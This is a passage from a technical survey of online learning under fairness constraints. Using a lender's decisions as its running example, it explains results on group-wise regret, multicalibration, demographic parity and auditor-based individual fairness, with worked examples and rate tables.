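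The learner errs on about 5% of group A and 95% of group B. It makes about 2,001 errors in total, and either expert makes 2,000, so its regret is close to zero despite the gap between the groups. On longer sequences, the gap approaches 100 percentage points. The proof covers any low-regret learner whose probabilities depend only on the difference between the experts' losses. This class includes follow the perturbed leader with a constant learning rate, which adds random noise to each expert's record and then follows the expert with the best noisy record.

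With separate copies at the same learning rate, the total is again about 2,000 errors, but each group now has about 1,000. Group B has almost 900 fewer errors than before, and group A has almost 900 more.

The adversary has to control when each group arrives, which the proofs against equalized odds did not require. Real applicants won't arrive with such precise timing, but a milder version is plausible. If one group applies mostly in the months after conditions change, while the lender still uses an outdated scorecard, that group will receive a disproportionate share of the errors.

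### Learners that follow drift

Separate copies alone aren't enough. Multiplicative weights keeps error rates equal partly because it adapts slowly to change. Theorem 5 shows that learners that track change better lose this property, where tracking better means having low regret against a comparator that may switch experts a few times, a form of dynamic regret.

Suppose that 2,000 people from group A arrive first, that each expert is wrong about 1,000 of them, and that the expert A's copy currently favors is wrong in every round. The learner then errs on at least half of group A. Then 2,000 people from group B arrive. Expert 1 is wrong about the first 1,000 and expert 2 about the rest, so both experts have the same 50% error rate in each group. But someone who switched from expert 2 to expert 1 at the right moment would make no mistakes on group B. A tracking learner must come close to that,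 and under the usual guarantees its mistakes on group B grow only with the logarithm of T. The gap between the learner's error rates on the two groups therefore approaches 50 percentage points.

Ordinary multiplicative weights would keep following Expert 2 after the switch, because Expert 2 has a lead of 1,000 when it starts to fail. B's copy would therefore err on about half of group B, as A's copy does on group A.

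The argument also works if a fair coin, rather than an adversary, decides which expert is right about each member of group A. Every learner then errs on half of group A in expectation, and the experts' error rates in the two groups are still equal apart from chance variation. A gap near 50 percentage points therefore requires only one group whose outcomes are unpredictable and another in which the correct expert changes once.

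Following drift conflicts directly with keeping error rates equal across groups. A learner that follows drift well makes fewer errors on a group whose drift is easy to follow, so to keep the rates equal, it would have to perform worse on that group than it could. In this example, equality does not benefit group A, because multiplicative weights errs on about half of it too.

### Equal errors can hide opposite treatment

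Blum and colleagues raise an objection to their own measure. Suppose there are two groups of college applicants, each with 100 people, 50 of them qualified. A racist admissions officer who admits everyone in the first group and no one in the second makes 50 errors in each, which satisfies equalized error rates even though the officer has rejected every qualified applicant in the second group and none in the first.

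They recommend the measure for settings where all mistakes are about equally harmful, such as speech recognition or recommender systems. Whether lending is such a setting is debatable. A creditworthy applicant who is turned down has an obvious complaint. Blum and Lykouris point out that someone who receives a microloan and can't repay it may also be badly harmed, but that doesn't make the two harms equal.

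### Low regret within every group

The weaker aim of Blum and Lykouris, to do nearly as well on each group as the best rule for that group, also suits overlapping groups. A woman over 60 belongs to at least two groups, so the method of separate copies does not determine which copy to use for her. A copy for every combination of groups would work, but ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, many of which would contain hardly anyone.

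Their solution uses sleeping experts, which are experts that give advice in some rounds and abstain in others:

1. For each group, and each rule that might be used on that group, the lender creates an expert. A rule proposed for three groups becomes three experts. Rules meant for the whole population become experts that are always awake.
2. When a person arrives, the experts for that person's groups wake up and the others sleep.
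3. The learner picks one awake expert at random, in proportion to the experts' weights, and follows its advice.
4. After the outcome, each awake expert's score rises by the learner's expected loss minus the expert's own loss. Sleeping experts' scores stay as they are.

In AdaNormalHedge, the algorithm that Blum and Lykouris favor, an expert's weight is large if its score is high relative to the number of rounds it has been awake, and zero if its score is −1 or lower. Suppose an expert is awake only for people over 60 and keeps beating the learner on them. Its score and weight rise each time, until the learner follows it often enough that the expert has little advantage left. Results for younger applicants can't lower its score, because it is asleep when they arrive.

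With N experts in total and T(g) people in group g, the regret within the group is of order

$$\sqrt{T(g)\,\log N}$$

on any sequence, simultaneously for every group. With N = 100 and ignoring constants, a group of 400 could suffer about 43 more errors than under its best rule, or 11 per 100 people. A group of 40,000 could suffer about 429, or 1 per 100. If the best rule for each group errs 10% of the time, the bound allows error rates of 21% and 11%. These are ceilings, and the small group may do much better, but the theorem promises it far less.

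The guarantee also does not ensure equal error rates in the long run. If the best available rule for one group errs 10% of the time and the best for another errs 30% of the time, a learner that matches both rules has no regret within either group, but its error rates differ by 20 percentage points.

The shared learner in Theorem 4 fails the weaker aim, since it makes 1,896 errors on group B and either expert would have made 1,000. The tracking learner in Theorem 5 can meet it despite a gap near 50 points, because it does at least about as well on each group as the best fixed expert. A designer who adopts this aim can therefore let the learner follow drift without making it do worse on any group. Like static regret in general, though, the aim doesn't require the learner to follow drift, and a learner that errs on half of group B in that example also meets it.

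Adding experts over time is a partial remedy. If an outside body finds a better rule for some group after a recession, the lender can add that rule as a new expert, and the guarantee applies to it from then on.

When groups overlap, a group can have an incentive to withhold its own rule. Suppose everyone belongs to group B and half of them also belong to a smaller group S. One general rule is wrong about everyone in S and right about everyone else. Each group also proposes a rule of its own that errs 20% of the time. The best combination uses S's rule for members of S and the general rule for the rest, and it errs on 10% of the population. AdaNormalHedge doesn't find this combination because the general rule's score depends on everyone. The general rule errs on half of them, so it loses to B's own rule, and the learner errs on at least 15% of group B. If B had withheld its rule, the general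 rule would have been the only one left for people outside S, and the error rate would have been about 10%.

Running a separate copy of multiplicative weights for every combination of groups removes this incentive, at least over long sequences. This again follows from the two-sided bound, because removing an expert can't much help a learner that never does much better than its best expert.

All these results assume full-information feedback. For a lender that sees outcomes only for the people it approves, Blum and Lykouris add random exploration. In one version, the lender divides the sequence into stretches of $T^{1/3}$ people, approves one random person in each stretch regardless of the experts' advice, and updates the sleeping experts only from those people. With 40,000 applicants, there are about 1,170 stretches of 34 people. The bound on regret within a group rises to order $T^{1/6}\sqrt{T(g)\log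 N}$. With N = 100, that is about 2,500 errors, or 6%, for a group that includes everyone, which is still informative. For a group of 400, it is about 250 errors, or 63%, which is too weak to be useful. Two other versions remove the dependence on T, but one bound grows exponentially with the number of groups, and the other is of order $T(g)^{3/4}$ and is even weaker for the group of 400 if there are three or more groups.

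### Too many rules or groups to list

The sleeping-experts method keeps a weight for every pair of a group and a rule, which is impossible when there are infinitely many rules, as with linear scorecards. *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by giving each group its own learner, which trains on that group's members. Sleeping experts then choose among the learners of the groups a person belongs to. Twenty groups need twenty learners, however many rules there are. The regret within a group is that of its own learner plus a term of order $\sqrt{T(g)\log|\mathcal G|}$, where $|\mathcal G|$ is the number of groups. The guarantee still holds on any sequence.

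In Acharya and colleagues' synthetic test, an ordinary online regression had low regret over the whole population but linearly growing regret in every group. The best linear model for each group had a total squared error of roughly 33, and the new method's total was about 20 lower than the ordinary regression's. The new method also had lower regret in a test on medical costs, with groups based on age, sex, smoking and body mass. The pattern persisted when the researchers sorted the synthetic data by one of the groups and the patients by age. Sorting makes the data non-i.i.d., but the drift is artificial, and the medical costs themselves did not change over time.

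Listing the groups becomes the bottleneck when there are very many of them, such as all the groups that small decision trees can define. The usual solution is an optimization oracle, a routine that takes weighted examples and returns the best rule, or the best pair of a group and a rule, without going through them one by one. Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024) note in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning* that, even without groups, no efficient algorithm can use such an oracle to guarantee sublinear regret against a fully adversarial sequence. The statistical guarantee holds for arbitrary data, but achieving it efficiently for very large classes requires some limit on the adversary.

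One limit that they study lies between i.i.d. and adversarial data. In each round the adversary chooses a distribution of applicants, based on everything so far, but no kind of applicant may become more than $1/\sigma$ times as common as in a fixed reference distribution. The outcomes remain fully adversarial. If $\sigma$ is 1, the applicants are i.i.d. If it is 0.1, any kind of applicant can become ten times as common as usual. The regret within each group is of order

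$$\sqrt{\frac{d_V\,T\log T}{\sigma}},$$

where $d_V$ measures how flexible the groups and rules are. Moving from $\sigma = 1$ to $\sigma = 0.1$ roughly triples the bound. This suits a lender whose customer mix shifts within known limits, provided that it can draw samples from the reference distribution. It doesn't cover the arrival of a kind of applicant that the reference distribution lacks.

The bound depends on T rather than on the size of the group. With 40,000 applicants, $\sqrt{T}$ alone is 200, which is half the size of a group of 400. Deng and colleagues obtain a bound that adapts to group size when the lender knows all possible profiles in advance. With M possible profiles, this bound is of order $M^{1/4}\sqrt{T(g)}$, ignoring logarithms, and the adversary can present them in any order.

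*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) assumes that applicants are i.i.d. but lets an adversary choose the outcomes. Before each applicant arrives, the learner draws many pairs of a group and a rule, favoring pairs that would have beaten it so far. It then picks at random one of the drawn pairs whose group contains the applicant and follows its rule. Whatever the outcome, the learner's expected loss on the applicant therefore equals the average loss of the drawn rules that apply, so those pairs can't beat it on average.

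This gives regret of order $\sqrt{d_V T}$, ignoring logarithms, with high probability for all groups at once. The lender needs no samples beyond the applicants it sees. Without extra samples, Deng and colleagues' method for i.i.d. data has regret of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million applicants, ignoring the other factors, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 errors and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

"Efficient" here means that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it may still be far too slow in practice. To reach the stated rate, it calls the oracle T + 1 times per round, or about 100 million times in total for 10,000 applicants. The oracle must also optimize over groups and rules together. Okoroafor proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient procedure can in general build such an oracle from separate oracles for groups and rules. It is an open question whether a learner could reach the same rate with the two separate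 oracles.

If the outcomes are i.i.d. as well, sleeping experts can produce a single predictor for future applicants. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) does this by processing the sample in any order and averaging the learner's predictions. For a group with n members in the sample, the excess error is generally of order $\sqrt{\log(N)/n}$, the same rate as on an adversarial sequence. It falls at the faster rate of $\log(N)/n$ under extra conditions, for example if the group's best rule beats every competing rule by a fixed margin in each part of the group where people share all the same memberships. For a group of 400 and N = 100, the faster rate would cut the excess error from about 11% to about 1%, before constants. A margin that holds only on average over the whole group isn't enough, because for some distributions no learner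 can then beat the slower rate.

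## Proofs about calibration within groups

A learner can keep its forecasts calibrated within every group on any sequence of people, even one that an adaptive adversary chooses. Unlike equalizing error rates, this doesn't require starting with fair experts.

The lender now announces a probability $p_t$ that applicant t will repay, and then sees the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. The calibration error adds up the mismatches over all the forecast values v that the lender uses:

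$$\sum_{v}\;\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}(p_t-y_t)\Bigr| .$$

If the lender forecasts 70% for 1,000 people and 730 of them repay, that forecast adds 30 to the total. Dividing the total by T gives the average error per person. The multicalibration error is the largest total for any one group, counting only that group's members.

### Why calibration is possible on any sequence

As with yes-or-no decisions, an adversary can defeat any lender that doesn't randomize. Here, it can choose outcomes that make every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Randomizing solves the problem if the adversary must choose the outcome before seeing the lender's random draw.

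Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof. Suppose first that the lender knows the adversary's strategy. It can then work out each applicant's true chance of repaying and announce it honestly, rounded to one of m evenly spaced values. Two kinds of error remain. Rounding shifts each forecast by at most 1/(2m), or T/(2m) in total. There is also luck: among k people with the same forecast, the number who repay typically differs from its expected value by up to about $\sqrt{k}/2$. This adds up to at most $\sqrt{mT}/2$, which happens when the lender uses all m forecasts equally often. For a million applicants, the bounds are:

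| Forecast values (m) | Rounding | Luck | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 1,600 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 15,800 | 0.016 |

The two terms balance at $m = T^{1/3}$, where the total is $T^{2/3}$.

A real lender doesn't know the adversary's strategy, but von Neumann's minimax theorem applies because the game has finitely many rounds, forecasts and outcomes, and both sides may randomize. If the lender has a good reply to each strategy it might face, then by the theorem it also has a single randomized strategy that does as well against all of them. The average error of 0.01 for a million applicants therefore holds on any sequence. Hart recalls that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, who first proved that calibration is always possible, had their paper rejected several times because the result "cannot be true".

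### Many groups at once

The minimax argument proves that a strategy exists but doesn't construct one. Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026) construct one in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration*, using AdaNormalHedge, the same sleeping-experts algorithm that gives low regret within groups. For every group and every forecast value, the experts track whether that forecast has been too high or too low. When an applicant arrives, the lender combines the records for that applicant's groups and looks for a forecast distribution that won't worsen those records, whatever the outcome.

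Often, two neighboring forecasts are enough. Suppose that 60% has been too low for the applicant's groups, with weight 3, and 61% has been too high, with weight 1. The lender announces 60% with probability 1/4 and 61% with probability 3/4. If the applicant repays, the record for 60% gets worse and the record for 61% gets better. If the applicant defaults, the reverse happens. In both cases, the two expected changes cancel except for a small error from the spacing of the forecasts.

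Covering more groups takes more records, but the number needed grows slowly. With |G| groups, methods in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) and *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online $\ell_1$-Multicalibration* (Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla, 2025) keep the total error to about $T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log|G|}$, up to further logarithmic factors. Going from 10 groups to 1,000 raises this bound by a factor of about 1.7. For collections too large to list, the second paper gives a method that uses an optimization oracle and has an average error of order $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 0.03 for a million applicants, compared with 0.01 for the earlier bound.

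These bounds are much weaker for small groups. A bound of 10,000 on the total error limits the average error to 0.01 for a group that includes all million applicants, but only to 0.1 for a group of 100,000, and it guarantees nothing for a group of 10,000. If the groups don't overlap, the lender can run a separate forecaster for each. Hart's bound then limits the average error in the group of 10,000 to about 0.048.

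The lender also has to see which groups an applicant belongs to, and has to learn the outcome for everybody, including people it rejects.

### Whether a learner can do better than $T^{2/3}$

Without groups, a lender can slightly reduce its calibration error by giving dishonest forecasts. Honest forecasts still have some error due to chance, and dishonest ones can offset part of it. If people with a forecast of 60% have happened to repay more often than that, the lender can give the same forecast to someone whose true chance is 55%, and the two errors partly cancel.

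*Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) used a strategy of this kind to lower the exponent by a tiny, unspecified amount. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, gave the first explicit figure, $T^{0.662942288}$. For a million applicants, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to about 9,500, ignoring constants. Their proof uses the minimax theorem, so it doesn't provide a usable algorithm. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, gives a polynomial-time algorithm that beats $T^{2/3}$, but it takes on the order of $T^{7/2}\log T$ steps, or about $10^{22}$ for a million applicants. The best known lower bound is $T^{0.54389}$, or about 1,800, so the true rate is unknown.

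For calibration within groups, the rate is known. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proved in January 2026 that $T^{2/3}$ is unavoidable, even with only three groups, if membership can depend on the forecast. Here is the construction for a million applicants:

1. Each application states the applicant's true chance of repaying. This is one of the 51 whole percentages from 25% to 75%, and applicants cycle through them in a fixed order.
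2. Each applicant repays with exactly that chance, independently of everyone else.
3. The first group contains applicants whose forecast is too high by at least some small margin $\eta$, the second those whose forecast is too low by at least $\eta$, and the third everyone else.

Let $\eta$ be 0.1 percentage points. If the lender is always dishonest, it accumulates an expected error of at least 0.001 per applicant, or 1,000 in total. Errors in opposite directions belong to different groups, so they can't cancel. One of the first two groups therefore has an error of at least 500.

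If the lender is always honest, everyone is in the third group. About 19,600 people have each true chance, and the number who repay typically differs from its expected value by about 53. Over the 51 values, these differences add up to about 2,700. Adjusting forecasts within the margin can remove at most 1,000 of that total, which leaves about 1,700. The lender also can't give the same forecast to applicants with different true chances, since no forecast is within 0.1 points of two whole percentages.

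A lender could also mix the two, for example by being honest about the 60% applicants until their luck evens out and dishonest afterwards. The proof shows that this doesn't avoid the error. If a constant fraction of rounds are honest, the luck in them is still of order $\sqrt{mT}$, however the lender chooses those rounds. If few are honest, the error accumulates in the first two groups. With m and $\eta$ chosen to balance the cases, both errors are of order $T^{2/3}$.

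Even a lender that announces every applicant's chance correctly has an error of about 2,700, because the measure counts luck as miscalibration. This impossibility has little to do with drift or unfair treatment, since the applicants follow a regular cycle, their chances never change, and the lender can read those chances off the application.

When groups depend only on the application, a fixed number of them can't force the higher rate. The lender can run a separate plain forecaster for every combination of groups, which multiplies the error by a factor that is large when there are many groups but doesn't grow with T. But about $\log^3 T$ groups are enough to force the higher rate, or roughly 2,600 for a million applicants, ignoring constants. The proof defines these groups by patterns over the 51 or so possible chances. Weighted combinations of the patterns can approximate the answer to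 any question of the form "is this applicant's true chance above v?", so a lender that is often dishonest will have a noticeable error in at least one group.

### Comparison with i.i.d. data

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) gives the corresponding rates for a predictor trained on T i.i.d. examples and then applied to the same population. The table shows total errors, with the averages for T = 1,000,000 in parentheses. Both ignore constants and logarithms.

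| | I.i.d. data | Any sequence |
|---|---|---|
| No groups | $T^{1/2}$ (0.001) | between $T^{0.544}$ and $T^{0.663}$ (0.0018 to 0.0095) |
| Fixed number of groups | $T^{1/2}$ (0.001) | same as with no groups |
| Number of groups grows with T | $T^{2/3}$ (0.01) | $T^{2/3}$ (0.01) |

Without groups, i.i.d. data make calibration easy, because the lender can estimate the overall repayment rate and give everyone that forecast. With a growing collection of groups, i.i.d. data lose this advantage, because the worst i.i.d. population is as hard as the worst adversary. Allowing arbitrary drift therefore doesn't change the exponent in the error rate.

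Part of the difficulty comes from treating forecasts of 60% and 60.1% as unrelated. Smooth calibration error is a less strict measure that lets errors on nearby forecasts offset each other. Without groups, the best rate that can be guaranteed for it on every sequence is $\sqrt{T}$, according to *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026).

Real sequences may be much easier than the worst case. The algorithm of Huang and colleagues starts with a single forecast value and adds finer ones only in the ranges it uses often. If everyone has the same chance of repaying, it needs few values and accumulates little error from chance. Without groups, its total error is of order $\sqrt{T}$ if the repayment rate stays constant, and $\sqrt{JT}$ if the rate is constant on each of J stretches. For a million applicants and 10 stretches, the average error is about 0.003. With 100 stretches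 it is 0.01, no better than the worst case. For gradual drift, the error depends on the rate's average distance from its median. If that distance is 2 percentage points, the average error is about 0.004. The algorithm can be run without knowing in advance which case applies.

In October 2026 the same researchers extended this approach to more than two outcomes in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration*. A loan might be repaid on time, repaid late, restructured, partly written off or lost. With n outcomes, the error is of order

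$$n^{1/(s+2)}\,T^{(s+1)/(s+2)},$$

where s is the number of independent directions in which the outcome probabilities vary. With five outcomes and no restrictions, s is 4 and the average error for a million loans is about 0.13. If every borrower's probabilities are some blend of the same two profiles, one sound and one struggling, s is 1 and the average error is about 0.017. The blend can change arbitrarily from one borrower to the next. If the probabilities never change, s is 0 and the average error is about 0.002. This guarantee covers groups as well, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

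### Adding demographic parity

Forecasts satisfy demographic parity when their average is the same in both groups. Chzhen and colleagues study whether a lender's forecasts can satisfy both demographic parity and calibration. In their model, applicants are independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution, while an adversary controls who repays. The lender sees the application but learns the applicant's group only afterwards.

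Their answer uses Blackwell's approachability condition, which requires the lender to have a good enough reply to every fixed strategy of the adversary. Here a strategy is a rule that sets each applicant's chance of repaying, and a good enough reply is a forecasting rule that achieves both aims on average over the population. If the lender lacks a good enough reply to even one such strategy, the adversary can use it in every round and keep the lender away from its target forever.

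Plain calibration and demographic parity pass this test. The lender can respond to any rule by forecasting the overall repayment rate for everyone. This forecast is calibrated and equal across groups, but useless for deciding who should get a loan.

Calibration within each group is usually incompatible with parity, for a simple reason. If forecasts are calibrated within a group, the group's average forecast equals its repayment rate. When 50% of group A and 20% of group B repay, calibrated forecasts must therefore differ by 30 points on average. More generally, let $\varepsilon$ be the two groups' average calibration errors added together, and $\delta$ the gap between their average forecasts. Then

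$$\varepsilon + \delta \;\ge\; \text{the difference in repayment rates}.$$

The best trade-off depends on how large the adversary can make that difference. Let D be the total variation distance between the groups' applications, meaning the largest difference between the groups in the share of any set of applications. If the application shows only whether someone has a steady job, and 50% of group A and 20% of group B have one, D is 0.3. Chzhen and colleagues prove that, for any $\delta$ up to D and apart from rounding, the smallest error a lender can guarantee is:

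| | Smallest $\varepsilon$ | With D = 0.3 and $\delta$ = 0.3 | With D = 0.3 and $\delta$ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment depends only on the application | $D-\delta$ | 0 | 0.3 |
| Repayment can also depend on the group | $1-\delta$ | 0.7 | 1 |

In the first row, the worst case is that everyone with a steady job repays and everyone else defaults. The lender can forecast 100% and 0%, which is calibrated but has a gap of 30 points. It can also forecast 35% for everyone, which closes the gap but is 15 points too low for group A and 15 points too high for group B.

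In the second row, the adversary can make all of group A repay and all of group B default. The lender can't tell the groups apart well enough to forecast this accurately. Even its best forecasts are too low for the half of group A without a steady job and too high for the fifth of group B with one. If the lender could see the group, D would be 1 and it could always be calibrated within groups, but its average forecasts for the two groups might then differ widely.

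The framework also covers other pairs of aims. A lender that doesn't see the group can have low regret within each group if the application reveals the group, or if the group affects neither the payoffs nor the adversary's choices. Chzhen and colleagues give counterexamples outside these cases.

### What drift in the population removes

The adversary in this model can change the repayment rates at will, so drift in outcomes is no problem. Drift in who applies is another matter, because the lender chooses its forecasting rule by averaging over an estimate $\hat Q_t$ of the distribution of applicants, Q. The proof bounds the typical distance between the lender's average result and its target by

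$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{T}} \;+\; 4M \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} e_t ,$$

where $e_t$ is the typical total variation distance between $\hat Q_t$ and Q, and K and M are constants that depend on the size of the payoffs. The second term is the only addition to Blackwell's original proof. For a fixed Q with finitely many kinds of applicant, $e_t$ falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$ and the whole bound goes to zero. Much slower learning would also be enough. But if the population keeps moving and the estimate is always 0.05 behind, the second term stays at 0.2M, however long the lender continues.

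The lender also has to estimate each group's share of applicants, because the target depends on those shares. The target can therefore change as the population drifts.

The guarantee itself can fail, not just its proof. Suppose 1,000 people from groups A and B apply for loans in each of two years. In the first year, 800 are from group A and 60% of each group repay. In the second, 800 are from group B and 30% of each group repay. A lender that forecasts 60% for everyone in the first year and 30% for everyone in the second is calibrated and treats the groups alike in each year. Yet over the two years the average forecast is 54% for group A and 36% for group B, a gap of 18 points. If each group had made up half the applicants in each year, there would be no gap.

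A forecast of 45% throughout would have satisfied both aims over the two years, but the lender would have had to know about the second year in advance. If the 60% rate had continued, 45% would have been 15 points too low for everyone.

### Calibrated overall, wrong every year

Calibration within groups doesn't require the population to stay the same, but it only describes the forecasts over the whole sequence. Suppose a lender forecasts a 60% chance of repayment for everyone over ten years, and each group has the same number of applicants every year. In the first five years, 80% of group A and 40% of group B repay, and in the last five the rates are reversed. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated within both groups over the decade, but every year they are 20 points too low for one group and 20 points too high for the other. If the lender needs a 70% chance of repayment to break even, it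 turns away everyone in group A during the first five years, when lending to them would have been profitable.

The lender can treat each calendar year as a group, since the date is part of the application. With 100,000 applicants a year, the general bound of 10,000 allows an average error of 0.1 in each year. Because years don't overlap, the lender can instead start a new forecaster every January. Hart's bound then limits the average error in each year to about 0.022, but the bound for the decade rises from 0.01 to 0.022. Neither method protects applicants in a recession that runs from July to the following June. Protecting them would require a guarantee that holds over every interval of time.

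## Proofs about individual fairness

Individual fairness requires a learner to treat similar people similarly, so it compares individuals rather than group averages. If an auditor checks the learner's decisions as they are made, the learner can limit the number of unfair rounds on any sequence of people, even without knowing in advance who counts as similar.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the idea in 2012. They assumed a measure d of how much two people differ for the task at hand. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the lender approves applicant x, the lender treats x′ unfairly compared with x when

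$$\pi(x) - \pi(x') > d(x,x') + \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a tolerance. Writing down such a measure is hard in practice. Later work therefore relies on an auditor who, as Bechavod and Roth put it, "knows unfairness when she sees it". In each round k applicants arrive together. The auditor looks at their applications and approval probabilities, and either names one pair that the lender has treated unfairly or stays silent. The auditor never has to say how similar the two people are or how large the violation is.

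### Turning complaints into training examples

An ordinary online learner minimizes prediction errors, so the lender converts each complaint into errors:

1. The lender sets its approval probabilities, and the applicants' outcomes arrive.
2. If the auditor names a pair, the lender adds C copies of the applicant with the higher probability to its data, each with a false record of default. It also adds C copies of the other applicant, each with a false record of repayment.
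3. If the auditor stays silent, the lender adds nothing.
4. An ordinary learner, such as multiplicative weights, updates on the real and artificial examples together.

The expected number of errors on the artificial examples is $C + C\,(\pi(x)-\pi(x'))$, so the learner can reduce it only by narrowing the gap between the two applicants' values of $\pi$.

Suppose Anna and Ben apply in the same round and both would repay. The tolerance is 0.2 and the auditor privately judges the difference between them to be 0.1, so the auditor complains about any gap in approval probability above 30 percentage points. The lender chooses at random among three rules, and its current weights give Anna a 90% chance of approval and Ben 50%. The auditor complains about this 40-point gap, and the lender adds 30 copies of each applicant. With Hedge and a learning rate of 0.01, the weights change as follows.

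| Rule | Real errors | Artificial errors | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve both | 0 | 30 | 50% | 56% |
| Approve only Anna | 1 | 60 | 40% | 33% |
| Approve neither | 2 | 30 | 10% | 11% |

The gap falls from 40 points to 33. A second identical round would reduce it to 27, and the auditor would then have nothing more to report.

Complaints can't go on forever, because each one puts the lender at least one error further behind a policy that is slightly fairer than necessary and would satisfy the auditor even at a tolerance of 0.1. Such a policy has a gap of at most 20 points between Anna and Ben. A complaint means the lender's gap exceeded 30 points, so the lender expects at least 30 × 0.1 = 3 more artificial errors than the fairer policy. It can make up at most 2 of these on real errors, because there are only two applicants.

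A low-regret learner with d rules has regret of order $(C+k)\sqrt{T\ln d}$ on the combined examples, which limits both the real regret and the number of complaints. Ignoring constant factors, with ten rules, C = 30 and two applicants per round, the limit is about 49,000 complaints in a million rounds (5%), or about 4,900 in 10,000 rounds (nearly half). The argument works for any order of arrival and any outcomes.

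### Paying for complaints with accuracy

However, the limit on complaints rises if the lender first makes fewer real errors than the best fixed fair policy in rounds without complaints. A lead of 100,000 errors raises the limit by 100,000. The $\sqrt{T}$ rate for complaints therefore assumes that no such lead builds up. This is plausible when all rounds look alike, but less so under drift, where a learner that adapts can do much better than any fixed policy. *Monotone Individual Fairness* notes that with a small penalty, such a lead can even offset a violation in every round.

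A larger penalty C per complaint removes the need for the assumption. The lead can't exceed kT, the total number of real decisions, so a larger penalty reduces the number of complaints the lead can offset. Letting C grow like $T^{1/4}$ limits complaints to order $T^{3/4}$, but it also increases the learner's losses, which raises the regret bound to $T^{3/4}$.

*Monotone Individual Fairness* improves on this with a penalty that starts at zero, rises after each complaint and slowly decays while the auditor is silent. On any sequence, the lender then has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and violations in at most order $T^{3/4}$ rounds.

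### When the lender sees only some outcomes

Under one-sided feedback, the lender doesn't even know how many errors it has made. Bechavod and Roth solve this by charging half an error for every rejection:

| | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 0 | 1/2 |
| Would default | 1 | 1/2 |

Approving a good borrower now gives a loss 1/2 lower than rejecting them, and approving a bad one gives a loss 1/2 higher. These differences are exactly half the true differences in error, so a learner with low regret on these losses also has low regret on real errors. The lender still has to estimate the loss from approving the applicants it rejected, which slows learning.

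Complaints don't depend on outcomes, so the auditor can compare two rejected applicants as easily as two approved ones. Measures such as equalized odds do depend on outcomes. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), the lender has to predict the missing outcomes with a model before it can estimate its own unfairness, so errors in the model can become errors in the fairness estimate.

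The table gives the proven rates, with values for a million rounds in parentheses. They ignore constants and logarithms.

| Outcomes seen | Method | Regret | Rounds with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | *Monotone Individual Fairness* | $T^{1/2}$ (1,000) | $T^{3/4}$ (32,000) |
| All | The same, balanced | $T^{2/3}$ (10,000) | $T^{2/3}$ (10,000) |
| Approved only | Bechavod and Roth, slow version | $T^{4/5}$ (63,000) | $T^{4/5}$ (63,000) |
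| Approved only | Bechavod and Roth, efficient version | $T^{41/45}$ (293,000) | $T^{41/45}$ (293,000) |
| Approved only | *Monotone Individual Fairness* | $T^{2/3}$ (10,000) | $T^{5/6}$ (100,000) |
| Approved only | The same, balanced | $T^{7/9}$ (46,000) | $T^{7/9}$ (46,000) |

The slow version keeps a weight for every rule. The others use an optimization oracle, but they are efficient only when any two rules in the class disagree on at least one applicant in a small test set.

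The bound on violations in the first row also contains a factor of at least $k^{3/2}/\alpha$. With ten applicants per round and a tolerance of 0.2, that factor is about 158, and the bound is uninformative until there have been more than 600 million rounds, each of which a person has to audit. Real learners may do far better than the bound, but the proof doesn't show it.

These appear to be the best rates published for learning from auditors, and nobody has proved how many violations are unavoidable. More recent work on similarity-based fairness does not use an auditor. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) limits how fast decisions may change as people's features change. With $d \geq 4$ features, its regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T}$ for learning the rewards plus $T^{(d-2)/(d-1)}$ for fairness. With ten features and a million rounds, those terms are about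 1,000 and 215,000, so fairness accounts for nearly all of the regret.

### What only i.i.d. data can provide

A lender would like to eventually stop auditing and use a fixed policy. If applicants are i.i.d., it can set each new applicant's approval probability to the average across its past policies.

The averaged policy can exceed the auditor's tolerance by $q/T$ on a pair only if at least $q$ of the $T$ policies treated that pair unfairly. Suppose the policies' chances of treating a random pair unfairly sum to 1,000 over a million rounds. This is the $\sqrt{T}$ rate, so it relies on the assumption about the lender's lead. The averaged policy can then exceed the tolerance by $q/T$ on at most a fraction $1{,}000/q$ of pairs. With $q = 31{,}600$, it exceeds the tolerance by more than 3.2 percentage points on at most 3.2% of pairs. Its error rate is also close to that of the best fair policy.

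The lender needs the i.i.d. assumption to estimate from past complaints how it would treat a random future pair of applicants, so the estimate fails under drift. Suppose the lender has audited a million rounds of salaried applicants when self-employed people start to apply. The averaged policy may treat two similar self-employed applicants completely differently, and nothing in the record of complaints would reveal it. The online guarantee still holds because it includes new complaints as they arrive and the learner adjusts to them, but this requires the lender to keep paying the auditor.

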